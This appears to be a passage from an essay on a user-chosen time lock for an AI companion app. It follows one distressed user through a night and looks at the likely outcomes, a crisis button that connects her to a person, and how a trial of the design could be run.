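On Thursday at half past eleven, her ex-husband rings to say he is getting married again. Ten minutes later she opens the app, finds it locked, and the wait begins. Her note reads, "Ring Anna. She said any time."

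She might ring Anna, which is the best outcome the design can produce. She might be glad she did, since people who talked to a human stranger found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected. But those people had agreed to take part in a study, and ringing a sleeping sister is harder. A note written in a cheerful mood on Sunday may also look glib on Thursday. A user with no one to ring would see a blank line there, which could be worse than seeing nothing.

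She might give up and go to bed. When the app one sec imposed a much shorter wait, people abandoned about a third of their attempts to open an app. Those people were mostly acting out of habit and she isn't, so the proportion would probably be lower for users like her. The companion app's records would also look the same whether she fell asleep or lay awake crying.

Or she might open another chatbot, much as many self-excluded Swedish gamblers found somewhere else to bet. The design is most likely to fail this way, and a single company can't prevent it.

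If she waits the ten minutes, she gets her twenty minutes. The companion should then be as kind as usual, because being colder would punish her for using an exception she agreed to while calm. It also needs to let her leave when the time is up. Twenty minutes is a guess and may be too short for this conversation.

The crisis line is a harder design problem than the length of the conversation, because she has nowhere to type during the wait and the software can't detect that she is in danger. The app could let her write a message while she waits and check it for signs of risk, but that would encourage her to confide in a program that doesn't answer. A simpler fix is a button marked "I'm not safe" that connects her to a person at once and never opens the companion, so she can't use it to get around the lock.

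On Friday morning the app asks whether the lock was too strict. She is calm again, so she may underestimate how bad Thursday was and keep the lock as it is, or blame herself for having needed the twenty minutes and make it stricter. The app would do better to ask her twice, once as the conversation ends on Thursday and again on Friday, and show her both answers on Sunday when she decides whether to renew the lock.

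A trial of this design could randomly assign volunteers to the lock with a wait, a lock with no override, or no lock. Each morning, it could ask them how they had slept, whether they had used another chatbot, and whether they had needed someone and had no one. For safety, the group with no override would still need the button that reaches a person. The trial would have to last long enough to include some bad nights, because two weeks of ordinary evenings would make the strictest lock look best.
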